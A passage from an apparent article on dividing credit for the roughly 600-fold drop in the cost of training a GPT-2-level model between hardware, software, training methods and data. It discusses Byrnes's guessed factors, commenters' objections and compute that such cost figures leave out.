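The falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 shows how hard it is to divide the credit. Byrnes quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. By early 2026, Karpathy's open-source project nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training took three hours on eight newer chips and cost $73, about 600 times less.

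Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, offers this rough breakdown. The factors are guesses, and the last column converts them into shares of the total.

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better architecture and training methods | 5 | 25% |
| Software better suited to the particular chips | 2.5 | 14% |
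| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor has some support, since operations per dollar improving by 30 percent a year would grow about sixfold over seven years. The other three factors are much less certain. They have to multiply to 100 to give the right total, but 10, 2.5 and 4 would also do this and would make methods look far more important than data.

Patel and Han's later experiment provides a rough check on these guesses. Its separate gains for data and recipes are fairly close to the guessed 8 and 5, but its combined gain is about 15, well below the 40 that comes from multiplying the guesses. If the combined gain were also 15 for nanochat, hardware and software would have to account for a factor of 40 instead of 15. This suggests that guessing each factor separately can count some of the same improvement twice. It doesn't refute the breakdown, because nanochat used different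 data, methods and tests.

Commenters on the post also disagreed about the software factor. One pointed out that large training runs used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' theoretical speed throughout 2019 to 2025, which leaves less than a factor of two for software to explain. Byrnes argues that keeping this figure roughly constant can take a lot of engineering work. If a company buys more chips, the added communication between them might lower the figure from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers might then bring it back to 60. One could credit the engineers with a 1.5-fold gain or count the whole increase as more compute, but doing both would count the same gain twice.

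The line between data and methods is just as unclear. Another commenter argued that the training problems used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would have been useless before someone invented the method, and that the method needs the problems. Dividing credit for the improvement between them raises the same problem as dividing GPT-1's 5.6 points.

A model's training data can also depend on compute that isn't counted in the model's own training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute by learning from BERT's outputs. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Similarly, nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face filtered with the help of ratings from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If that model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the smaller Llama 3, its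 training took about 20 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and the $73 figure for nanochat includes none of it.
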